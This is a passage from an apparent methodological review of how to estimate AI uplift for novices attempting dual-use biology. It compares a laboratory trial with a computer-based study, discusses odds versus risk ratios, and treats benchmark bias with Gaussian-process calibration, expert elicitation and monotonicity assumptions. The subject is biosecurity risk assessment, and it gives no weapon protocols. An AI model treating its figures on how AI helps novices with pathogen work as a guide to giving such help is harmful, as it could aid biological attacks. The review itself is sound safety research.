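CLoVER and similar methods assume that the expensive data source is unbiased. Random assignment makes the trial's estimates correct on average, but only for the participants, tasks and models in the trial. A safety threshold concerns other people, who would be attempting something harder.

Organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants did each task separately, so nobody had to carry one product through the whole process. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether a novice could set up a working laboratory or complete a full project. These simplifications probably raised the success rate in both groups, but they didn't necessarily change the ratio between them. The ratio would change if AI were much more or much less useful for the parts that the trial left out. Uplift varies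 with the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of biology problems solved on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. A determined attacker could spend months learning, and other companies might build tools that make the same model more useful. Righetti suggests that, for these reasons, trials may underestimate how much AI helps in the real world.

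Some evidence points the other way, because people who used the models more weren't clearly better at growing cells. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is too wide to rule out a substantial benefit. Heavy use also wasn't randomly assigned, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from the transcripts that the models often gave wrong advice, so poor use wasn't the whole problem.

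It is also unclear where on the capability scale to place the trial's result when fitting a curve, because participants could switch freely among models of differing capability from three companies. OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of the text, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. The mix also changed during the 39-day trial, when the organisers added GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, though these models were probably added too late to affect the result much.

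*Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for this reason. It also warns that control groups may use AI anyway. That seems to have been a minor problem here, since only four of the 76 people reported doing so. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had experience with such trials and found that fast-changing models and uneven familiarity with AI cause problems in many fields.

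The obvious remedy is to give the trial its own bias term, as CLoVER does for each cheap source. If that bias had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the pooled estimate would rise from 0.32 to 0.44, and adding participants could not bring it below 0.3. The 0.3 is only illustrative. We can't estimate the real value from paired runs, because there is no more accurate source to pair with a human trial, so someone would have to judge how large the bias is.

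### Novices and experts

Gupta and colleagues interpret developers' safety frameworks as largely requiring uplift studies to use non-experts. They define a non-expert in biology as someone who has completed at least one college course in a relevant subject but has no degree in the field. Only 22 of Active Site's 153 participants reported a bachelor's or master's degree in any subject, so most had less training than the people described in Anthropic's threshold, who have roughly an undergraduate science degree.

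Critics argue that novice trials reveal danger too late. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a model should become useful to experts before it becomes useful to beginners. By the time a trial shows that novices succeed, trained people may have had serious help for a year or more. Past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher.

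The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. The United States has roughly 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have a doctorate in biology. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, that would mean about 300 novices and 0.2 experts. Novices would then be the greater danger unless an expert was at least 1,500 times as likely to succeed. Experts may have that large an advantage. About one novice in 17 completed three simplified tasks in a laboratory with everything supplied, and a novice's chance of completing a real weapon unaided could be thousands of times smaller. The calculation also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to kill on that scale.

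Even if the reply is right about which group is more dangerous, it doesn't answer the point about timing. Uplift for novices and uplift for experts are different functions of x, each with its own crossing point, and a trial of novices is little help in finding where the experts' curve crosses. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts. Righetti considers such trials essential but much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Experts also differ widely in skill, so a good design might have each person do one task with AI and a similar one without it.

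The threshold would also need to change. If 60% of experts can complete a task without AI, the highest possible risk ratio is 1.67, because no more than 100% can succeed with it. A model could never cross a threshold set at a doubling on that task, however much it helped. Developers would need to give experts harder tasks or measure the time saved instead.

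## The study of novices on computer-based biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, came out eight days after the laboratory results and reported a much larger effect from much the same models. Most of the team were at SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. Participants answered biology questions at a computer and earned $28 or $50 an hour. Even if they had all used the full time allowed, their pay would probably have come to less than $100,000, whereas the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million in all. Staff and question-writing would add to the cost, but the study still falls between a benchmark and a laboratory trial in price.

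### Participants and tasks

The study had two groups of novices. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 people had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, and they usually did one long task each, either with AI or without it.

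The tasks came from eight test sets. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with disease-causing organisms. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a question in four of the sets, four to six hours in three others, and 13 hours for the longest task, a virology design problem in several parts. When they had access to AI, they could compare answers from models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several from Anthropic. The models' usual safeguards stayed on, unlike in the laboratory trial.

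The ten people in the first group supplied all the human answers for six of the eight sets. The 206 questions are a reasonable sample of problems, but ten people are too few to represent novices well.

### What the study found

Accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for novices with it, so the risk ratio, the measure used for the laboratory trial, is about 3.4. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio.

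The odds ratio and the risk ratio diverge much more when success is common. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with AI and 32.4% without it. The risk ratio is 2.4, but the trial reported an adjusted odds ratio of 7.0. A developer who compared that 7.0 with a threshold for the risk ratio would be using a number almost three times the actual risk ratio.

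Uplift depended heavily on the task. With AI, average scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and from 16.7% to 77.8% on a coding task about DNA fragments. On the 13-hour virology problem, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it 58.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI had little to add there because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. Scale AI reports in its summary that the gaps were largest on longer, more complex tasks, but the 13-hour problem was the longest task and showed no clear benefit from AI.

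Experts working without AI had scores on four of the test sets, and novices with AI did better than them on three. On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The exception was a molecular biology test, where the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. But extra time can't be the whole explanation, because novices without AI had the same 90-minute limit and scored 5.1% on the virology test.

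Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Participants knew whether they had AI. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it. The researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions for the 13-hour task. A few participants found questions from two public test sets, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers.

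### Models alone and novices with models

On many of the tests, a model working alone scored higher than the novices who were using models. A novice who had copied the best model's answers would have done better.

This makes it possible to measure one part of a benchmark's bias. Suppose a developer predicts uplift by dividing the model's score by the score of novices without AI. The actual uplift is the score of novices with AI divided by the same baseline. The baseline cancels, so the prediction's error on the log scale is ln(model's score / score of novices with AI).

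| Test set | Model alone | Novices with AI | Error in predicted log uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 25.3% | +0.67 |
| LAB-Bench | 60.5% | 42.2% | +0.36 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.1% (average model) | 41.3% | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.1% (best model) | 27.8% | −0.28 |

The first error is almost as large as a threshold set at a doubling, which is 0.69. The last error has the opposite sign. Zhang and colleagues think that exchanging messages with a model helps most on open-ended questions. They may be right, but this set is also one of those whose questions some people found online. Refusals can also lower the score of a model tested alone. On the 13-hour problem, two of the four models tested this way refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero.

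Novices lost accuracy partly because they didn't know when to trust the models. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half said they were unsure which model's answer to believe. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone with no background in biology who checks a correct answer can easily replace it with a wrong one, even though checking is normally a good habit.

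A larger medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), traced where information is lost when people consult models. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked what might be wrong. Three older models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants described the case to the models, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because the participant had left out symptoms. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, which was worse than the control group, who used search engines and their own knowledge. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, so choosing among them was hard. Scores on medical exam questions hardly correlated with how well people did, and simulated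 users didn't predict the results well either.

A benchmark used to locate a threshold must also measure the differences between models accurately. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this with 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. The gap between people using the two models was 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's model, that corresponds to a scale factor ρ of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Subtracting a constant from the benchmark would not correct this error, because the error grows with the difference in capability. Across questions, a model's own accuracy correlated only at about 0.27 with how much it improved people's answers.

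Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study compare people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether people add anything to the model's output or merely pass it on. This condition is easy to run for computer-based tasks but not for lab work, because a chatbot can't grow cells by itself.

### Why the two studies disagree

The laboratory trial's pooled estimate was a risk ratio of 1.42. Comparing it with 4.16 gives a gap of ln 4.16 − ln 1.42 = 1.07, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Using 3.4 instead gives a gap of 0.87.

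That figure is uncertain. The standard error is roughly 0.2 for the computer study, after converting its interval to risk ratios, and 0.32 for the trial. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about 0.1 to 1.6, so the uplift on the computer tasks could have been anywhere from slightly larger than in the laboratory to five times as large.

If the gap is real, the most likely explanation is the difference in tasks. Within the computer study, the ratio ranged from 0.9 on the 13-hour problem to 5.4 on the virology test, a wider spread on the log scale than the gap between the studies. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues add that experts write benchmark questions in technical language. A novice in the laboratory has to notice the problem and work out how to describe it before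 a model can help.

How each study measured success also matters. In the laboratory, people could repeat a task as often as they liked for weeks, so those without AI could learn from their failures. More than half of them grew cells, so the risk ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8. In the computer-based study, where about 5% of people without AI succeeded, the ratio could have reached 20.

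The participants also differed between the studies. Half of the people in the laboratory trial studied a biological subject, which probably helped the control group. Most of the ten people who answered the written questions had no such background, and some participants in the computer study had tested AI models before. These differences would tend to increase uplift in the computer study. Safeguards would tend to reduce it, though only about 10% of participants with AI mentioned trouble getting past them.

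One pair of results can't show how much of the gap came from the tasks and how much from the participants. The tasks could account for 0.7 and the participants for 0.17, or the reverse, and the results would be the same. To separate the two, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by giving the computer questions to the laboratory participants before they start.

The gap also doesn't show how biased either study is. If the trial correctly measures the uplift a real attacker would get, the computer study overstates it by 0.87, but if the trial understates it by 0.40, the computer study overstates it by only 0.47. The two results are equally consistent with both cases. They also come from a single generation of models, so they don't show whether the gap grows or shrinks as models improve.

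### Whether the sources form a ladder

A natural ranking of the three sources by fidelity puts benchmarks at the bottom, computer-based studies in the middle and laboratory trials at the top. SecureBio proposes a similar hierarchy of evidence, which rises from theoretical arguments through model evaluations to uplift studies on biological tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues would also favour laboratory trials, because they define real uplift as an improvement in what an untrained person can actually do.

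This order seems right for a novice working alone, but it is less convincing for other threats. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, points out that a novice could use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or a largely automated "cloud laboratory" carry it out. The novice's manual skill would then hardly matter, and the computer study would resemble the threat more closely than the laboratory trial would.

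Some evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) falls between the computer study and the laboratory trial. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, and that the institute tested this capability in a real laboratory. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise states that AI-written protocols proved feasible in practice. A ratio near five is much closer to the computer study's result than to the laboratory trial's. This suggests that carrying out the work is what limits novices, although the participants and models differed.

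In Kennedy and O'Hagan's chain, a benchmark could inform the estimate for the laboratory only through the computer study. But a benchmark that tests whether a model can diagnose a sick cell culture from a photograph might predict laboratory results better than a written exam taken by novices. Because it is uncertain which source predicts better, and the answer may depend on the threat, it is safer to give each source its own bias, as CLoVER does.

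### Measuring the similarity between safe and dangerous tasks

Even a laboratory trial uses a harmless task in place of the one that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to judge how good the substitute is. Experts rate both tasks on 18 characteristics, such as complexity, the biology required, the tools needed and how easily someone could detect the activity. The similarity between the safe proxy task and the dangerous target task is

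S = Σwᵢpᵢtᵢ / (Σwᵢpᵢ × Σwᵢtᵢ)

where pᵢ and tᵢ are the two tasks' ratings on characteristic i, and wᵢ is its weight. A second formula converts S into the probability that the proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

Here "valid" means that uplift on the proxy has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the target, across many pairs of tasks. Researchers would estimate β₀ and β₁ from such pairs.

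In the worked example, the proxy task is designing a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target task is planning how to acquire biological materials with dangerous uses. Their similarity is 0.78, which gives the proxy an 88% probability of being valid. Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the values of β₀ and β₁ (0.75 and 1.59) for illustration, and these give similarity little influence. A proxy with no similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid, and a similarity of 1 would raise that only to 91%. The first formula also needs correcting, because doubling every weight halves S.

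The standard for validity is also low. By the formula from the engineering review, even a free source with a correlation of 0.25 would reduce the squared error by only 6%. Elsewhere in the same paper, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, which requires a correlation of 0.5.

The general idea is still useful. S would act as a kernel over tasks, as the lake algorithm used a kernel over locations, so results on one task would inform estimates for similar ones. The two biology studies could supply some of the first pairs of tasks, such as computer questions about DNA assembly and actual DNA assembly at the bench.

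Fitting the formulas for a dangerous target is harder, because nobody can ethically measure uplift on the target itself. Vaccaro and colleagues would first validate proxies against other, similar tasks and then extend the results to the dangerous one. But in their example, the proxy and the target differ most in how easily others could detect the activity and how much harm it could do at scale. Differences like these make the proxy safe to test, so pairs of safe tasks can't show how much such differences affect uplift.

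## A worked calculation: one benchmark, one trial and an unknown bias

In this invented example, a developer has one benchmark, can afford one human trial, and wants to find where uplift reaches a factor of two, or 0.69 on the natural-log scale. The example is deliberately easy because the benchmark has no noise, its score is already converted into log uplift, and the trial is unbiased. The only difficulty is that the benchmark is off by the same unknown amount for every model.

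The developer has no prior knowledge of the true uplift g(x). Its best guess for the bias is zero, with a standard deviation τ of 0.5. If the benchmark reading for a model is exactly 0.69, the 95% interval for the true risk ratio runs from 0.75 to 5.3. This interval is wide, but a τ of 0.5 isn't pessimistic, because the overall result of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and the laboratory trial's pooled estimate differed by more than 0.5 on the log scale.

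### A constant bias

More benchmark runs don't reduce the 0.5. Running the benchmark again on the same model gives the same number, and running it on another model adds another unknown, that model's uplift. After testing a hundred models, the developer knows exactly how much their uplifts differ, but all hundred readings could still be too high or too low by the same amount.

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general rule for cases like this one, where the data determine only the sum of uplift and bias. Whatever the data, how that sum divides depends on what the developer assumed beforehand. If the developer had expected the general level of log uplift to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 1, the uncertainty would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, but more benchmark runs wouldn't reduce it further.

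A trial does reduce it. Subtracting the trial's result from the benchmark reading for the same model gives an estimate of the bias, with the trial's standard error e. The standard deviation of the bias then falls to

(1/τ² + 1/e²)^(−1/2)

Hong and colleagues' results for the laboratory trial had standard errors of 0.61 for the main outcome and 0.32 for the pooled estimate. Using these in the calculation gives 0.39 and 0.27, respectively.

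Suppose the benchmark reading for the tested model is 0.80 and the trial finds an uplift of 0.35, with a standard error of 0.32. The apparent bias is the difference, 0.45. Part of that could be noise in the trial, so we give the apparent bias a weight of 71%, which puts the estimated bias at 0.32. Subtracting this from a newer model's reading of 1.20 gives a corrected uplift of 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 1.41. The newer model has about a 76% chance of being above the threshold.

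We can convert uncertainty about uplift into uncertainty about the crossing point by assuming uplift rises by 0.4, another invented figure, with each generation of models.

| Evidence | Standard deviation of the bias | Uncertainty in the crossing point | Corrected risk ratio at which the chance of a doubling reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.50 | 1.25 generations | 0.88 |
| One trial, standard error 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.0 generation | 1.06 |
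| One trial, standard error 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.7 generations | 1.28 |
| Enough trials to reach 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 generations | 1.70 |

After one trial with a standard error of 0.61, a developer that accepts at most a 5% chance of missing a doubling has to act when the corrected ratio is 1.06. At that ratio, the model appears to make almost no difference to people's success.

Reaching a standard deviation of 0.1 would take about 36 trials if each had a standard error of 0.61, or 10 if each had a standard error of 0.32. If each trial cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, the total would be $68 million or $19 million. At two trials a year, the rate Righetti proposes in the retrospective for METR, the trials would take 18 years or five years.

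Testing several models in one trial would be cheaper, but all the comparisons would share the noise from a single control group. For the main outcome, the control group had five successes, which alone contribute a standard error of 0.43. Adding more AI groups doesn't reduce this error, so even an unlimited number of them would leave the standard deviation of the bias at 0.33. To reduce it further, organisers would have to enlarge the control group as well.

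### A bias that varies with capability

The bias probably differs between models. A benchmark might be nearly right for weak models and far too high for strong ones. CLoVER allows for this by modelling the bias with a separate Gaussian process. With a widely used smooth kernel, the biases of two models have a correlation of 0.61 if the models are one length scale apart, and 0.14 if they are two length scales apart.

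The table shows the standard deviation of the bias after one trial, for models at different distances from the one in the trial.

| Distance from the tested model | Standard error 0.61 | Standard error 0.32 | Perfect trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Half a length scale | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| One length scale | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Two length scales | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

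A trial with unlimited participants would measure the bias exactly for the tested model, but one length scale away, the standard deviation of the bias would still be 0.40. At two length scales, the trial would barely reduce it. Such distances are hard to avoid. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the model a developer wants to classify will usually be more capable than any tested in a trial.

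How widely a trial's result applies therefore depends on the length scale, which two or three trials are too few to estimate. Suppose a developer runs trials on two models, each with a standard error of 0.61, and compares the two estimates of the bias. If the bias is constant, the difference between the estimates is due to noise alone and has a standard deviation of 0.86. If the two biases are unrelated, the standard deviation is 1.12. A difference of 0.9 would be unsurprising in either case. Telling these two extremes apart with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 45 pairs of trials, or about eight pairs if the standard error were 0.32. Both figures assume that the developer already knows τ.

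Less noise would help but wouldn't solve the problem. In one test in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026), the statistical procedure received the exact bias at every measured point and still couldn't determine both the size of the bias process and its length scale, because rather different combinations of the two fitted about equally well.

Software will still return an estimate. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the length scale that makes the observed data most probable. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, proved that if noise-free measurements all differ from the prior mean by the same amount, the estimated length scale is infinite and the fitted process has no uncertainty. If three noise-free trials all showed a bias of 0.4, the software would therefore give a bias of exactly 0.4,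 with no uncertainty, for every model, including future ones.

Real trials have noise, which rules out that exact result. *Sharp Asymptotic Theory of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Processes* (2026) proves that, with noise, the estimates settle on the right values as the number of measurements grows. Three trials are too few for this to be reassuring, though it would be with thousands of sensor readings.

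### An unknown scale

So far the benchmark score has already been in units of log uplift. In practice, nobody knows how to convert it. Let z be the raw score, in arbitrary units, and suppose that

uplift = a + b·z

where a and b are unknown. One trial finds an uplift of 0.35 for a model at z = 1. Ignore the trial's noise.

| Slope b | Intercept a | Score at which uplift reaches 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
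| 0 | 0.35 | Never |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 1.68 |
| 1 | −0.65 | 1.34 |

All three lines pass through the trial's result, so the trial can't distinguish between them. Benchmark runs can't either, because they measure only z and not uplift. The developer therefore can't tell whether the next model will cross the threshold or no model ever will.

A second trial on a different model would give only a very rough estimate of the slope. If the two models are one unit of z apart and each trial has a standard error of 0.32, the slope has a standard error of 0.45. An estimated slope of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 1.4, which includes the slopes of all three lines in the table. Two models further apart would give a more precise estimate, provided the relationship is linear over the longer distance.

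Measuring a slope takes many models and many participants, as a trial outside biology shows. In Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did typical work tasks without AI or with one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by 8%. Judging by the reported p-value of about 0.04, the 95% interval for that figure runs from almost nothing to about 15%. The trial was affordable because the tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15 to $30. An eight-week laboratory trial with 13 AI groups would cost far more.

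The results for quality resemble the line with a slope of zero. Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Models trained with more computing power did better work on their own, but people produced work of about the same quality whichever model they used. A developer watching only the benchmark would have expected the quality of people's work to keep rising with better models.

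A slope from one kind of work may not apply to another. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Merali (2024) tested 13 models with 300 professional translators. Quality did rise with training compute, by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase, and the gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. We can't take the slope for novices attempting laboratory biology from either trial.

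### The simple machine

Engineers face a similar problem when they fit an imperfect model to measurements. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, illustrated it with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. Without friction, the work would be 0.65 times the effort. Friction wastes a share that grows with effort, so the actual work at effort x is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). An analyst who doesn't know about the friction fits a straight line through the origin and hopes to recover the 0.65.

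In *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015), a set of lecture slides, more data make this analyst more confident in a wrong answer. With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimated slope is 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it is 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012, so the true value is more than six standard deviations away. Unlimited data would give 0.565 with no uncertainty. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts measured. Unlimited data would give 0.605 at efforts up to 2 and 0.529 at efforts from 2 to 6.

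The same error misplaces a threshold. Suppose the analyst has unlimited data at efforts up to 2 and wants to know how much effort produces 3 units of work. Using the fitted line, the analyst would report an effort of 5.0 with complete confidence, but the machine needs 6.

The obvious remedy, which Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed, is to model the difference between the line and reality as a Gaussian process. Predictions inside the measured range then become more accurate as data accumulate. The estimate of the slope becomes much less certain, appropriately, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. More measurements at efforts between 0 and 4 also don't improve the prediction at an effort of 6. O'Hagan explains that for any slope there is some friction curve that makes the line fit reality perfectly, so even unlimited data can't show which pair is right. A developer trying to classify a model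 more capable than any in a trial is also predicting beyond the data.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true slope only when they gave the Gaussian process realistic information about friction. They specified that the loss is zero at zero effort, that it starts to grow slowly, and that it is growing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5.

Later work mostly agrees with the diagnosis and looks for weaker information that would be enough. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) confirms that the detailed constraints work well on the simple machine, but notes that they are strong and hard to obtain. It tries a milder one, that the bias averages zero over some range of low efforts. The slope then depends on the range chosen. It is 0.64 if the assumption is made only near an effort of 0.2, and 0.57 if it is made over the whole range from 0.2 to 4. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*,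 a physics textbook, likewise says that accurate knowledge of a theory's errors is often difficult to specify. Both it and *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) use only qualitative knowledge of where a theory is reliable. Physicists often have such knowledge because they know which effects a theory leaves out and when those effects become important.

*Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models* (2026) instead keeps the unknown parameters close to existing best estimates unless the data give good reason to move them. For uplift, no such estimate of the slope exists. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) lists many further remedies, all of which add information or assumptions. It warns that without them, the prior for the bias can remain a "permanent fixture" of the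 result no matter how much data anyone collects.

### Methods that guard against a bad cheap source

Some search methods don't assume in advance that the cheap source is reliable. Mikkola and colleagues showed that an irrelevant source can make a search worse, and that a low price isn't the only reason methods overuse it. When the irrelevant source cost 80% as much as the real function, one standard method still spent 82% of its budget on it. Performance also suffered when the user's settings overstated the quality of a poor but useful source.

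Their remedy departs from a search that uses only the expensive source only when the multi-source model is already fairly certain about the point that search would test next. Their experiments required a standard deviation of at most 0.1, on functions rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the proof to guarantee with 90% probability that the loss from using the cheap source stays below 0.1, the limit has to be about 0.05. Even then, the guarantee weakens exponentially with each round and is useful only at the start of a search, though a developer with three trials would still be in that early stage.

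In the invented case, the standard deviation after one trial is 0.27 or 0.39. If the developer set the limit at 0.1 on the log scale, it would need 10 or 36 trials before the rule allowed it to rely on the benchmark. Until then, the robust method consists of running human trials, which protects the developer from a misleading benchmark but saves no money.

Other methods estimate how the sources are related. *A Latent Variable Approach for Non-Hierarchical Multi-Fidelity Adaptive Sampling* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) places every source on a two-dimensional map, where sources that are close together have similar outputs. The user must identify the most accurate source but needn't rank the others. But the method finds the positions by maximum likelihood, so it needs enough expensive runs to show how far each benchmark is from the truth.

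*Adaptive multi-fidelity optimization with fast learning rates* (2026) presents Kometo, a method that needs no advance knowledge of how the bias shrinks as each evaluation uses more resources. It suits tasks such as choosing settings for a machine-learning program, where longer training runs give less biased results until the bias disappears. With benchmarks, by contrast, a developer can pay for more questions or harder ones, but no known series of increasingly expensive benchmarks ends at the result of a human trial.

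### Expert judgement

Experts might know enough about the bias for their judgement to replace some of the missing trials. A sound estimate of the bias with a standard deviation of 0.2 would contain as much information as nine trials, each with a standard error of 0.61. Nuclear regulators already use experts in this way, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts the same approach for AI because nobody has a direct mapping from capabilities to risk. For each level of capability, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.

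Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried something similar with Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had a model that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty. After excluding two people who had misread the question, they had complete answers from five experts, who worked in two groups.

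The groups disagreed about what the benchmark means. The three experts in one group gave an average of 39% for a model that can solve a puzzle that took people 123 minutes, and 58% for a 244-minute puzzle, so they would put a doubling somewhere between the two. The two experts in the other group gave 33% for the 244-minute puzzle, well short of a doubling. The groups were 0.57 apart on the log scale, more than the τ of 0.5 in the invented case. One group thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot, while the other thought isolated puzzles reveal little about messy real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that studies of actual uplift would help and that more such puzzles wouldn't. The size of the gap is uncertain, because there were only five experts and they had 15 minutes per puzzle, but the source of the disagreement is plausible.

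The median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected for the laboratory trial imply a log uplift of 0.81, but the trial's main outcome was −0.24. The difference of 1.05 is twice τ. Noise in the trial could account for a good part of it, and the forecasts differ from the pooled estimate by only 0.46. Still, this is no evidence that experts know the bias to within 0.2. To show that, they would have to predict the results of several trials, with errors that match their stated uncertainty. They would also need some reason to think the same accuracy holds for models not yet tested.

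A known fixed point, like friction being zero at zero effort, would be more convincing. One candidate is that a model with no relevant ability gives no uplift. If z = 0 marks such a model and the relationship is a straight line, the trial's estimate of 0.35 at z = 1 puts the threshold crossing at z = 1.98. But the pooled estimate's 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 0.96 on the log scale. At the upper end, the crossing is at z = 0.72, which the tested model, at z = 1, has already passed. At the lower end, there is no crossing. The straight line is also an assumption, which would be wrong if usefulness jumped suddenly.

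### Limits on the bias

A developer might not need to know the bias if it knew how large the bias could be. If the bias were guaranteed to be at most 0.3 in either direction, a model with a reading above 0.99 would be above the threshold, and one with a reading below 0.39 would be below it. The undecided range would be 0.6 wide, or one and a half generations at 0.4 per generation. If the bias could be as large as 1 in either direction, the range would be five generations wide.

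Kandasamy and colleagues prove guarantees for a search that uses such limits on the bias in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation* (2016), but they assume that the user knows the limits. Mikkola and colleagues respond that this assumption "hardly ever holds in practice". For AI, the limit would have to hold for every model on the scale, including ones that don't exist yet. A trial with a standard error of 0.32 can't confirm that the bias is within 0.3 even for the model it tested.

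Robotics researchers have met the same difficulty with algorithms that try only settings they calculate to be safe. These algorithms need an upper limit on a number that measures how sharply the unknown function can vary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that nobody can currently derive this limit from realistic prior knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the criticism, so the problem seems unsolved even for machines that engineers can measure thousands of times. The algorithm tries unsafe settings if the limit is too low, and gets stuck if it is too high because it can't show that any new setting is safe. A very cautious limit on a benchmark's bias would similarly leave almost every model unclassified.

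### Uplift that never falls with capability

The least demanding assumption is that a more capable model never gives less uplift. The developer then doesn't need to know the size of the bias or the slope, because it uses the benchmark only to rank models. If a trial shows that a model is below the threshold, every lower-ranked model is below it too, and if a trial shows that a model is above it, so is every higher-ranked model. This ranking is probably the most useful thing a benchmark can provide when its bias is unknown.

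The assumption doesn't help with a model that ranks above all the tested ones, because the slopes of 0, 0.5 and 1 in the earlier table all satisfy it. The crossing could still be at 1.34, at 1.68 or nowhere. Noise is also still a problem. With an estimate of 0.35 and a standard error of 0.32, there is about a 14% chance that the tested model is above a doubling, and most of that doubt would carry over to the models just below it in the ranking.

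The assumption could also be false. A more capable model might refuse more requests, or give answers that novices find harder to follow, and uplift would then fall as the score rose. To rule this out, researchers would need trials of several models with the same tasks and similar participants. They would also have to choose a benchmark for ranking the models, since two biology benchmarks may rank them differently.

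## RAND's analysis of biology benchmarks: is there one capability scale?

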